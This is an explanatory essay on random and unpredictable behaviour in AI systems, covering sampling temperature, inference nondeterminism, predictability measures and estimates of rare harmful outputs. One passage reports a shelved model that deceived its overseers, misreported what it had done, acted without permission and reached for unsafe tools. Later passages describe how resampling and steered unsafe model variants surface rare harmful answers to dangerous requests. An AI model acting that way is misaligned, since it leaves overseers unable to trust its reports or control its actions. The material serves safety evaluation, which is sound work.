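# Randomness and Unpredictable Behaviour in Advanced AI: When It Is Dangerous and When It Is Justified

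## What it means for an AI system to act at random

An AI system is unpredictable when the people who build, use or oversee it cannot tell beforehand what it will do. Much of this unpredictability is routine. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, giving some words better odds than others, which is why the same question can get two different answers. Poker programs bluff at random so that opponents cannot read them. Unpredictability matters more once a system can spend money or change files on its own, because a different choice of words may then lead to a different action. Many people who work on AI safety want such systems to be as predictable as possible, because a system is easier to supervise when people can foresee what it will do next. Yet well-understood results in game theory and machine learning support choosing at random in some situations, and at least one proposal for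 making powerful systems safer depends on it.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from vocabulary. People call behaviour "random" or "unpredictable" for at least four different reasons, and an argument that holds for one often fails for the others.

### Four kinds of unpredictability

Suppose a warehouse robot finds an aisle blocked and, to the surprise of the person watching, turns round and takes a longer route.

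An AI system may surprise people because its designers programmed it to choose at random. In that case, the designers know the odds because they set them.

An AI system can also act at random because of unintended noise. Its designers wanted the same response every time, but a sensor flickered or a processor rounded a number differently. Nobody chose the odds of these variations, and usually nobody knows them.

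A fully deterministic system can also be unpredictable. Some deterministic processes are too sensitive to small changes for anyone to forecast. One example starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). An error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step on average, so an initial error of one ten-millionth ruins the forecast after about two dozen steps. Other deterministic processes are hard to predict because they involve so many steps. A chess program with fixed rules and a fixed search depth plays the same move in the same position every time, but a spectator may have no way to learn the move in advance except by redoing the search. Some theorists hold that any system more intelligent than its observers will be unpredictable to them.

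Finally, the robot's camera may have detected a spill round the corner that the onlooker could not see. Anyone with the same camera feed would have expected the detour. Here the behaviour is unpredictable because the system has information that the observer lacks.

Each kind of unpredictability has its own remedy. A designer can change the odds of a deliberate random draw or remove the draw. Better engineering can reduce noise, simpler rules or more computing power for the observer can make a computation easier to foresee, and sharing information can close a gap in knowledge. The kinds do overlap, though, and the line between chance and ignorance depends on the observer. Statisticians call uncertainty from chance "aleatoric", with a coin toss as the stock example, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge "epistemic". But *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing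 Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that somebody who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss with better than even odds, so what looked like chance was lack of knowledge. The paper argues that the distinction makes sense only relative to a chosen model of the situation. That seems right, and it means that the question of whether a system is random is incomplete unless it specifies the observer.

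### Policies, draws and seeds

A policy is a rule that tells a system what to do in each situation. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same situation. A stochastic policy gives each available action a probability and then draws one. For the robot at the blocked aisle it might be:

- wait, with probability 0.7
- take a detour, with probability 0.2
- call a human, with probability 0.1

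The probabilities add up to one, and any action not on the list has probability zero, so this robot never tries to push through the obstruction. The draw is the single action selected on one occasion. Two robots with this policy may act differently at the same aisle, and so may one robot on two mornings, even though the policy stays the same.

Two further terms are useful for judging a policy. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a detour saves ten minutes nine times out of ten and loses twenty minutes the tenth time, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 minutes saved. A proxy objective is a measurable goal that designers give a system in place of what they want. The warehouse's owners want parcels to arrive undamaged and on time, but they may measure only the number of parcels moved per hour.

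Computers usually make random draws with a pseudo-random generator, a fixed algorithm that starts from a number, called the seed, and turns it into a long sequence that looks patternless. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from the seed 5, it produces 12, 15, 14 and 9. Dividing each by 16 gives roughly 0.75, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.56. If the robot waits on anything below 0.7, takes the detour from 0.7 up to 0.9, and calls a human above that, its next four actions are detour, call, detour, wait. Anyone who runs the same procedure again from the seed 5 gets the same four actions.

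A seeded generator is deterministic, but a bystander without the seed can predict its output only by the odds. How long this remains true depends on the generator. The toy one has only sixteen states, so a bystander who knows the rule and sees one number can work out all the rest. Cryptographic generators have vastly more states, and their designers build them so that earlier outputs give no practical help in guessing later ones. Even these are predictable if the seed is easy to guess. The people in charge of a system can keep the seed secret and use it to replay any decision afterwards.

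### Where chance enters a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress that this computation is deterministic, so the same weights, input and numerical conditions produce the same scores. The randomness comes from a separate procedure, the decoder, which then turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them.

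The conversion uses the softmax formula. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens and makes the probabilities add up to one, so p_i is proportional to exp(z_i / T). The temperature T controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. Hydari and Iqbal work through an example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, each treated as one token for simplicity. The table gives each step's score and its probability at two temperatures.

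| Next step | Score z | exp(z/1) | Probability at T = 1 | exp(z/2) | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 12.18 | 63.7% | 3.49 | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 3.86 | 20.2% | 1.96 | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 2.72 | 14.2% | 1.65 | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.37 | 1.9% | 0.61 | 7.9% |

Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 does not change the ranking, but it makes the least favoured step about four times as likely. At T = 0.5, that step's probability falls to about 0.1%. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores divided by T. Looking up the order is therefore exp(3.5), or about 33, times as likely as denying the request at T = 1, but only exp(1.75), or under 6, times as likely at T = 2. Every option has a nonzero probability at any positive temperature.

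To choose a token, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a pseudo-random number in that range. At T = 1, looking up the order occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.637 and escalation the stretch from there to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 escalates the case. With the same seed, scores and sequence of earlier draws, the decoder picks the same token again, and then the same next token. This is why Hydari and Iqbal insist that "stochastic" does not mean "unrepeatable".

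Temperature changes the odds of each option, but designers can also remove options before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With a threshold of 95% at T = 1, the agent in the table keeps its first three options, whose probabilities become about 65%, 21% and 14%, and it can no longer deny the request at this step.

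Outside developers have been losing these controls. Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings on Gemini 3.6 Flash and says future models will return an error if developers supply them. Anthropic already returns an error for non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A business that builds an agent on one of these models therefore has to accept the provider's choice of sampling settings.

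Setting the temperature to zero, where a provider permits it, makes most decoders take the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, but answers to the same prompt can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that one of the Qwen models produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

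The answers varied because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its steps. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and every later token then follows from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip gave identical results every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processor cores finishing in varying order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also traces the variation to batching. After the lab rewrote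 the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers matched. The new routines were slower, and in a separate timing test a 26-second job took 42 seconds with the lab's improved version.

How much hardware and batch size affect a model's output in practice is less settled. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt under five batch conditions. Only one output diverged, at token 58, and the paper presents this as proof that divergence can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found larger effects. With greedy decoding in a common low-precision number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size, with a standard deviation of up to 9%. The variation almost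 vanished in a higher-precision format.

These experiments also show how the four kinds overlap in a real system. The 80 texts were noise to engineers who wanted identical answers. The near-tie between two tokens made the process sensitive to small changes. The server would have produced the same outputs if given exactly the same set of requests, so a user's inability to predict the answer came from not seeing other users' requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) raises the question of whether "same input" should include the whole state of the server. An operator with complete logs could reasonably say yes, but that definition is of no use to a customer, who cannot see that state.

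These small differences can grow in an agent, a model that calls tools and acts on the results. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query in which a few tokens determine whether the agent retrieves only active accounts or pending ones as well. They add that fixing the random seed does not stop a web page from changing between runs.

### Knowing the odds and knowing the next action

You can know the distribution of a system's actions, meaning which actions are possible and how likely each one is, without knowing what the system will do next. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses a fair coin as an example. However many tosses you watch, you will never be more than 50% certain that the next one will come up heads.

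The warehouse engineers cannot predict what their robot will do at the next blocked aisle, but they know it will do one of three things, and they can check in advance that all three are acceptable. Over a thousand blocked aisles they should see about 200 detours, and if they count 300 they have good reason to look for a fault. A second robot might follow a fixed rule that nobody has managed to work out. Its actions involve no chance, but its owners cannot list what it might do, so they have nothing to check beforehand and no expected count to compare with the record. For most oversight purposes, the robot that chooses at random is the more predictable of the two.

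Language models fall between these robots. A developer with the weights can read off the exact probability of every next token, but an action usually takes many tokens. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of only twenty tokens. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the sequences that would, for example, delete a customer's file. The distribution over actions exists, but people mostly have to estimate it by running the system many times and counting how often each action occurs. A thousand runs will probably miss an action that occurs once in ten thousand.

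## Why predictable behaviour makes a system easier to keep safe

Engineers keep most machines safe by testing them before use, supervising them during use, and tracing the cause when they fail. All three tasks rely on people knowing roughly what the machine will do. The safety argument for predictable AI is that each task gets harder as the system's behaviour becomes harder to predict.

### What a test can show

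People use tests to judge how a system will behave in general from a small sample of its behaviour. If the warehouse robot responds acceptably at 500 blocked aisles in a trial, its owners infer that it will do so at the next 5,000. They assume that the later aisles will resemble those in the trial and that the robot treats similar aisles alike.

Random choice need not violate either assumption. A robot that takes a detour with probability 0.2 during the trial will do so with the same probability afterwards, as long as nobody changes the policy, and 500 aisles are enough to estimate that probability to within a few percentage points. The inference fails when behaviour depends on something the testers never varied. If the robot misbehaves only when it meets a second robot at a blockage, a trial with one robot will never reveal the fault, however long it runs.

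Aguirre (2020) notes in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that armed forces want to know when a weapon will act, and against what. For weapons that choose their own targets, this is difficult to establish in advance, because fighting can easily put them in situations unlike any in their training data. Aguirre was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an arms race in such weapons.

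### Reproducing a failure

Suppose an AI agent deletes the wrong customer's file. An engineer will usually start by running the agent again on the same input. If the agent deletes the file again, she can change one thing at a time until it stops. If it does not, she cannot tell whether the prompt, a tool's reply or chance caused the error, or whether a later run without the error means she has fixed it.

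Predictable behaviour is harder to get from language models than from most software, because a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines Lab found. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how batch size affects rounding. To compute a long sum, a chip splits it into blocks, adds up each block and combines the subtotals. Batch size affects where the splits fall, and therefore how the result is rounded.

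Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines for matrix multiplication and attention (the operation that lets a model relate each token to earlier ones) so that the splits stay the same for every batch. The lab released the code, and LMSYS built on it in SGLang, a program for running language models. Changing the hardware would not have been enough because, according to a passage from the lab's post quoted by Willison (2025), servers using ordinary processors or Google's specialised AI chips have the same source of variation as those using graphics chips.

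The lab found a benefit in training too. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task, and a training program adjusts the model based on their scores. Many methods assume that the software generating the attempts and the software doing the training give each token the same probability. Rounding differences break that assumption, and in the lab's experiments training became unstable unless the researchers applied a correction. When the probabilities matched exactly, training remained stable.

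Engineers can reproduce a model's random outputs without setting its temperature to zero if they record the seed and use consistent routines. Random sampling is often better for testing, because a deterministic model gives the same answer to a prompt every time, which reveals little about what it would do at the higher temperature its customers use. Sampling with recorded seeds lets engineers see the range of answers and reproduce any one of them.

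Being able to reproduce a failure does not mean being able to foresee it. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may give a very different one if someone moves a comma. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel, and is concerned more with whether anyone could have anticipated the failure than with whether anyone can explain it afterwards.

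### Planning, correction and responsibility

People near a system plan their behaviour around what they expect it to do. Warehouse staff can walk across a robot's path if they know it stops for pedestrians. If it stops for most pedestrians but not all, they have to wait until it has passed.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that an AI system that takes over a social function, such as deciding who gets a mortgage, inherits the standards people already set for human officials. One of these standards is being predictable to those it governs. Their example is the law, where judges follow old precedents even when a fresh look at the case might produce a better result. This lets people sign contracts knowing roughly how a court will enforce them. They could not plan their affairs if every judge simply sought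 the best outcome in each case.

This argument counts against some forms of randomness that are easy to test, because knowing the distribution often does little for someone who has only one case. Suppose a lender approved borderline applications with a published probability of 0.6. A regulator could check that rate across 10,000 decisions and would find the lender very predictable, but an applicant with one application would still not know whether to start looking for a house.

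Supervisors also need to anticipate what an agent will do, because they usually have to step in before an action takes effect. A supervisor who has no idea which of an agent's next hundred actions might be dangerous can either review all of them, which loses most of the benefit of using an agent, or review a few and risk missing a dangerous one. Zhou and colleagues cite warnings from research that putting a human in charge under these conditions can create a false sense of security.

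Unpredictable behaviour can also make it harder to hold anyone legally responsible for harm. According to Zhou and colleagues, liability for damage caused by AI applies when a different decision could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, the victim may have no case. They propose asking whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm, whether or not the designers did so. This standard seems sensible because otherwise a company could avoid liability by not investigating what its product might do.

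OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model built to handle more complex tasks without human help, in October 2026, but dropped the plan in late September because of concerns about supervision. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal the model had fallen short in tests of whether it followed human intent. It showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model.

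Both faults make an agent hard to supervise, because its users need to know what it will do without asking and have an accurate record of what it has done. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Journal's story, adds that Jain described a trade-off, in which a model that keeps strictly within its permissions may also give up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this "laziness".

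We can learn less from this case about randomness, because it is unclear from the press accounts whether the model overstepped consistently or only on some attempts at a task. OpenAI would presumably have held the model back even if it had overstepped consistently.

### A measure of predictability

Zhou and colleagues want "Predictable AI" to become a research field of its own, and they offer a formal measure. They score outcomes by their "validity", meaning how correct, safe or otherwise good the result is. Validity might be 1 if a self-driving car arrives safely and 0 if it does not. They then ask how well the best affordable predictor could forecast that score:

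Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ]

Here V is the validity to be predicted, v is its actual value, and H is everything known beforehand about the system, its users, the task and past results. F_b is the set of predictors that could be built with a budget b of resources such as data and computing power. Each predictor p̂ uses H to make a forecast, S is the penalty for an inaccurate forecast, and E averages that penalty over the cases that arise. The system's unpredictability, Q, is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in F_b can achieve.

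One suitable penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. If an event happens 70% of the time and nothing indicates when, the best forecast is always 0.7. The average penalty is then 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and more computing power cannot lower it.

The paper illustrates the measure with six self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but fail in different patterns. In a simplified version with two cars, Car A arrives safely on every straight road and fails on every winding one, and 62.5% of trips use straight roads. Car B also arrives safely on 62.5% of trips, but its failures follow no pattern that anyone can find.

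| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe arrivals if it makes every trip | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Best forecast | 1 on straight roads, 0 on winding roads | 0.625 on every road |
| Unpredictability Q (Brier score) | 0 | 0.234 |
| Trips the owner can identify as safe | 62.5% | none |

Car A's owner can keep it off winding roads and never lose a passenger. Zhou and colleagues call such a set of safe conditions a "validity envelope". It is the largest part of the system's possible workload in which average validity is at least ω and the average forecasting penalty is at most σ. With ω set at 0.99, car A's envelope contains all the straight roads, and car B's is empty.

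Because Q depends on the available predictors, a system can become more predictable without changing. If car B's failures turned out to happen in thick fog, an owner who bought a fog sensor could forecast them. A fully deterministic system may be practically impossible to forecast with the computing power people actually have, even though a predictor with unlimited computing power could forecast it perfectly.

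The measure also concerns outcomes, so a system can score well on it even when its next action is unknown. In one of the paper's examples, a language model writes a marketing speech. The client wants to be surprised by the wording but to know beforehand that the speech will follow the outline and contain nothing offensive. Similarly, if the warehouse robot chooses at random among waiting, taking a detour and calling a human, and all three are acceptable, then "acceptable" is a perfect forecast and Q is zero.

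Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers should give predictability priority over performance. How far that holds depends on how much harm a failure does and whether the user can decline a task. Suppose car C arrives safely on 80% of trips, again with no pattern to its failures. If failure means a crash, car A is clearly the better choice, because its owner can avoid every crash by declining the trips that would end in one, while C's owner can't tell which trips those are. If failure only means a late parcel and every delivery must be attempted, car C is better, because it delivers 80 parcels in 100 on time, compared with 62 or 63 for car A. Elsewhere, Zhou and colleagues take a milder position that is easier to defend. They prefer the more predictable of two otherwise equal systems, and recommend looking for the best available trade-offs between predictability and validity.

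### Predictable harm

The formula gives a car that crashes on every trip a Q of zero, the same as a car that never crashes, because both are perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore want developers to weigh validity alongside predictability.

Even so, foreseeable harm is usually easier to deal with. Nobody would get into a car that always crashes, and its makers would know at once that it had a fault. If a lender's software rejected every applicant from one district, the pattern would help those applicants prove discrimination in court.

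But predictability improves safety mainly when the people who can foresee a harm also have the means and a reason to stop it. The people who can forecast the lender's rejections may have no power over the lender, and those who do may profit from the rejections. Similarly, if operators cannot switch a system off, being able to predict exactly what it will do next does not make it safer.

### Surprises as security holes

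Sometimes an opponent is also trying to predict the system. Aguirre argues that commanders want autonomous weapons they can predict, but that once these weapons have to fight other autonomous weapons, the enemy can exploit their predictability. He expects designers to respond by giving the weapons more freedom to improvise. He thinks the machines will then probably react to one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and too quickly for people to intervene.

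In the discussion under his post, Aguirre asked whether a system could be both controllable by its owners and hard for an adversary to exploit, or whether these aims were hopelessly at odds. Yudkowsky replied that the question was already settled in computer security. Security engineers treat any behaviour that contradicts their understanding of a system as a bug, and probably as a step towards breaking in. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its emphasis on security, therefore treat every crash as a security problem. The system is not supposed to crash, so a crash shows that they are wrong about something in it, and they may also be wrong about its security.

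Yudkowsky made an exception for randomness within a narrow, well-understood range. Engineers randomise cryptographic keys and where programs store data in memory, but they do not randomise the programs' code.

Another participant thought the OpenBSD example was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenBSD is written largely in C, a language in which one memory error can let an attacker corrupt more and more memory until they control the whole program. In most other languages, a crash rarely indicates a security problem. A further reply defended the general principle that if a safety-critical system does something its designers thought impossible, they have misunderstood the system and may have misunderstood what keeps it safe.

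The two replies are compatible. A surprise always shows that somebody's picture of the system is wrong, but how alarming it is depends on how far one error can spread. On this view, an AI agent with broad access to files, passwords and networks is closer to a program written in C, because one bad decision can give the agent, or somebody manipulating it, the means to do greater damage. Errors can spread much less from an agent that can only draft replies for a person to approve.

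Yudkowsky's exception shows that Aguirre's two aims can sometimes coexist. The owners know every possible action and its odds, but the adversary cannot guess which one will be drawn. I think this works well for a cryptographic key, where every value is equally acceptable to the owner.

A weapon's possible actions are rarely so interchangeable, and restricting it to a short list that its commanders have checked may cause it to lose. Yudkowsky also said that he did not expect work on aligning very advanced AI to face an adversary unless things had already gone badly wrong, so his answer does not resolve much of Aguirre's worry about weapons.

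### Foreseeing a more intelligent system

All of this assumes that people can make a system predictable if they try. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that they cannot do so for a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals.

He argues by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

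The proof's step from predicting decisions to being equally smart is doubtful. Somebody with a copy of the program, the same inputs and a fast enough computer could run the copy first and read off its decision without becoming any smarter. If the person and the computer together count as being as smart as the superintelligence, then the proof rules out only unaided prediction, and overseers have tools. Their obstacles are practical. They may lack the computing power or the exact inputs, and running a copy of a dangerous system may itself be dangerous. Yampolskiy does cite results from computer science suggesting that the only way to learn what some programs will do is to run them.

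The conclusion also leaves room for predicting many decisions, because it denies only that people can predict every one. A club player facing a grandmaster can often foresee an obvious recapture. Yampolskiy himself says that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible.

Yampolskiy's examples include Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers did not know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, had pointed this out in 2008. You cannot always predict a stronger chess player's moves, because if you could, you would play at least as well yourself, but you can predict with some confidence that you will lose.

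A player who moves at random can be as hard to predict move by move as a skilled one, even though we should expect very different results from them. Suppose a beginner estimates the odds of each move the grandmaster might make, and a machine then picks its moves at random according to those odds. The beginner is just as unsure of the machine's next move as of the grandmaster's, but the machine will sooner or later blunder, and over a whole game it will play far worse.

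Some limits on what a system can do may also be foreseeable. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that, because chemistry is well understood, even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. The argument is much weaker in fields that people understand poorly. Human psychology is the standard example. People keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another, so a smarter system might find methods that nobody would have expected to work.

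Predicting that a system will reach its goal is reassuring only if the goal is the right one. The warehouse owners might correctly predict that a very capable robot will move more parcels per hour, its proxy objective, and still not know how many it will break. Yampolskiy adds that there are countless ways to reach any desirable result, and most have harmful side effects. He concludes that completely safe AI is impossible, but that people can still make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

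Restricting what a system can do lets people predict some of its behaviour without being as intelligent as it is. However clever the warehouse robot became, it could only wait, take a detour or call a human, provided the restriction held. The owners would have to check again whether all three options were harmless, though. Calling a human seems the safest today, but it might be the riskiest if the robot were much better at persuasion than the person who answered.

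## How small chances of a harmful action add up

The warehouse robot can never push through an obstruction, because its policy gives that action a probability of zero. Language models rarely have this guarantee. Softmax sampling gives every token a nonzero probability unless the designers exclude it, so a model that behaves well almost every time may still have a small chance of doing harm. The risk depends on how often people use the model and how much damage a single harmful output can do.

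### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a probability p of producing a harmful answer. The chance that one conversation passes without harm is 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, so that what happens in one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all n of them pass is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one harmful answer is whatever remains:

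P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The average number of harmful answers is np. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), so only the product np really matters. Here are the results for a p of one in ten million:

| Conversations | Average number of harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63.2% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |

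If a chatbot causes harm in one of every ten million conversations, a company that tests it on 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day with the unchanged chatbot, about ten a day will end in harm.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. In their example, a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce one harmful output a day on average. They treat the chance of at least one harmful output as roughly equal to that average, but this approximation only works when the average is well below 1. In this example, the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day is 63%.

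Real conversations are not fully independent. A news story may prompt thousands of people to ask the same question on the same afternoon, and the chatbot may handle that question badly. The long-run average number of failures is still np, where n is the number of conversations and p is the average chance of failure in each, because averages add whether or not events are independent. But the failures arrive in clusters, with more days that have few or no failures and a few days that have many.

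### What a clean test rules out

A test that finds no failures still says something about how common they could be. Suppose n conversations all pass. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance of a clean test to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so np ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n trials finds no failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

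After 100,000 clean conversations, meaning ones with no harmful answer, the company can rule out rates above about 3 in 100,000. With 100 million conversations a day, the system could still be giving 3,000 harmful answers daily. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, the company would need 30 million clean conversations.

The rule also assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones and that the testers recognise every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to about 6/n. Many safety tests put each question to a model once or a few times, far too few to find rare failures. Even after ten refusals in a row, the probability that the model will comply the next time could be as high as 26%.

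### Temperature and unlikely options

Temperature has a much larger effect on very unlikely options than on plausible ones. At temperature T, an option that scores 10 below the best one is e^(−10/T) times as likely as the best one. The last column shows how often a model would choose it in 100 million draws if the best option had nearly all the remaining probability.

| Temperature | Likelihood relative to the best option | Roughly one in | Times chosen in 100 million draws |
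|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 485 million | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,000 | 4,500 |
| 2 | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 150 | 670,000 |

Halving the sampling temperature squares the ratio between the probabilities of two actions, and doubling it takes the square root. A temperature change that users would hardly notice in ordinary answers can therefore make a rare action thousands of times more or less common.

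Unlikely options also add up within a single draw. If 50,000 tokens each scored 10 below the best, then at T = 1 they would together be more than twice as likely as the best token. At T = 0.5 their combined share would be about 0.01%. Top-k and top-p sampling deal with this by removing the least likely tokens, but they work on one token at a time. They may not block a command that deletes the wrong folder, because each of its tokens may be likely enough to keep.

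A low temperature helps only if the harmful option is unlikely. If a model gives the harmful option its highest score, lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to choose it.

### When one bad draw outweighs the good ones

Suppose an AI agent saves an office five minutes per task, but once in 100,000 tasks it deletes the only copy of the firm's records, which would take 10,000 hours to recreate. That is 600,000 minutes, or an average of 6 minutes per task. The office therefore loses a minute per task on average by using the agent, even though 99,999 tasks in 100,000 go well. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, there is a 99% chance that no deletion would occur, and the office would appear to have saved 5,000 minutes.

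Now suppose the office keeps a backup, and restoring it takes ten hours. The average loss falls to 0.006 minutes per task, and the agent is clearly worth having. Its behaviour is just as random as before, but somebody can now undo the mistake.

The average also hides the effect on a single firm. A firm that gives the agent 100 tasks a day has about a 31% chance of losing its records within a year. If the loss puts the firm out of business, it can't make up for it with time saved on later tasks. So a small chance of an irreversible action calls for more caution than the same chance of a mistake that people can fix.

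### Asking the same question again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much chance affects a model's refusals by putting 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. He made 20 attempts per request, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, and had another language model label every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

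Larsen changed only the seed at each temperature and found that the average share of requests whose label changed rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Some of the variation at temperature 0 came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical texts. Part of the overall variation also came from the distinction between refusing and answering partially. Counting partial answers as refusals cut the average share of unstable requests across all 20 attempts from 24.9% to 11.4%.

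Copyright requests were by far the least stable, and self-harm requests were the most stable. Larsen suspects that the models are inconsistent where their training left the boundary unclear. He also found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at the highest temperature. The models' answers may have become too muddled to be useful, so this is weak evidence that a high temperature is safe.

Larsen recommends about three to ten samples per request for tests that mix temperatures. That is sensible for finding out what a model usually does, because he checks each small sample against the majority label. It is much less useful for finding rare failures, since a request that the model refuses 19 times in 20 still counts as a refusal. He also calculates that an attacker would need a median of two tries for requests that the model fully complied with at least once. This figure leaves out most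 requests that a model grants less than about once in 20 attempts, because 20 attempts would usually not reveal them.

Angell and colleagues looked for rarer answers. They sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak (wording that tricks a model into ignoring its training), and compared the results with a single greedy answer.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
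|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For most of these models, nearly all the requests looked safe after one answer, but a large share no longer looked safe after 10,000. The models are small, and neither experiment shows how often the largest current systems would fail. But both show that a single answer is a poor guide to what a model might do on the next attempt.

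### Forecasting failures too rare to see

As an event gets rarer, brute-force sampling soon requires too many runs. An event with probability μ occurs on average once per 1/μ ordinary runs, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, and the shortage of examples also makes it hard to train a second model to find them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as impractical for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

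Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate small chances of harmful answers with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original. The original's rate of harmful answers is then 0.2 / 2,000, or one in 10,000. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harm reliably.

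*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, so it does not need an unsafe version. It periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

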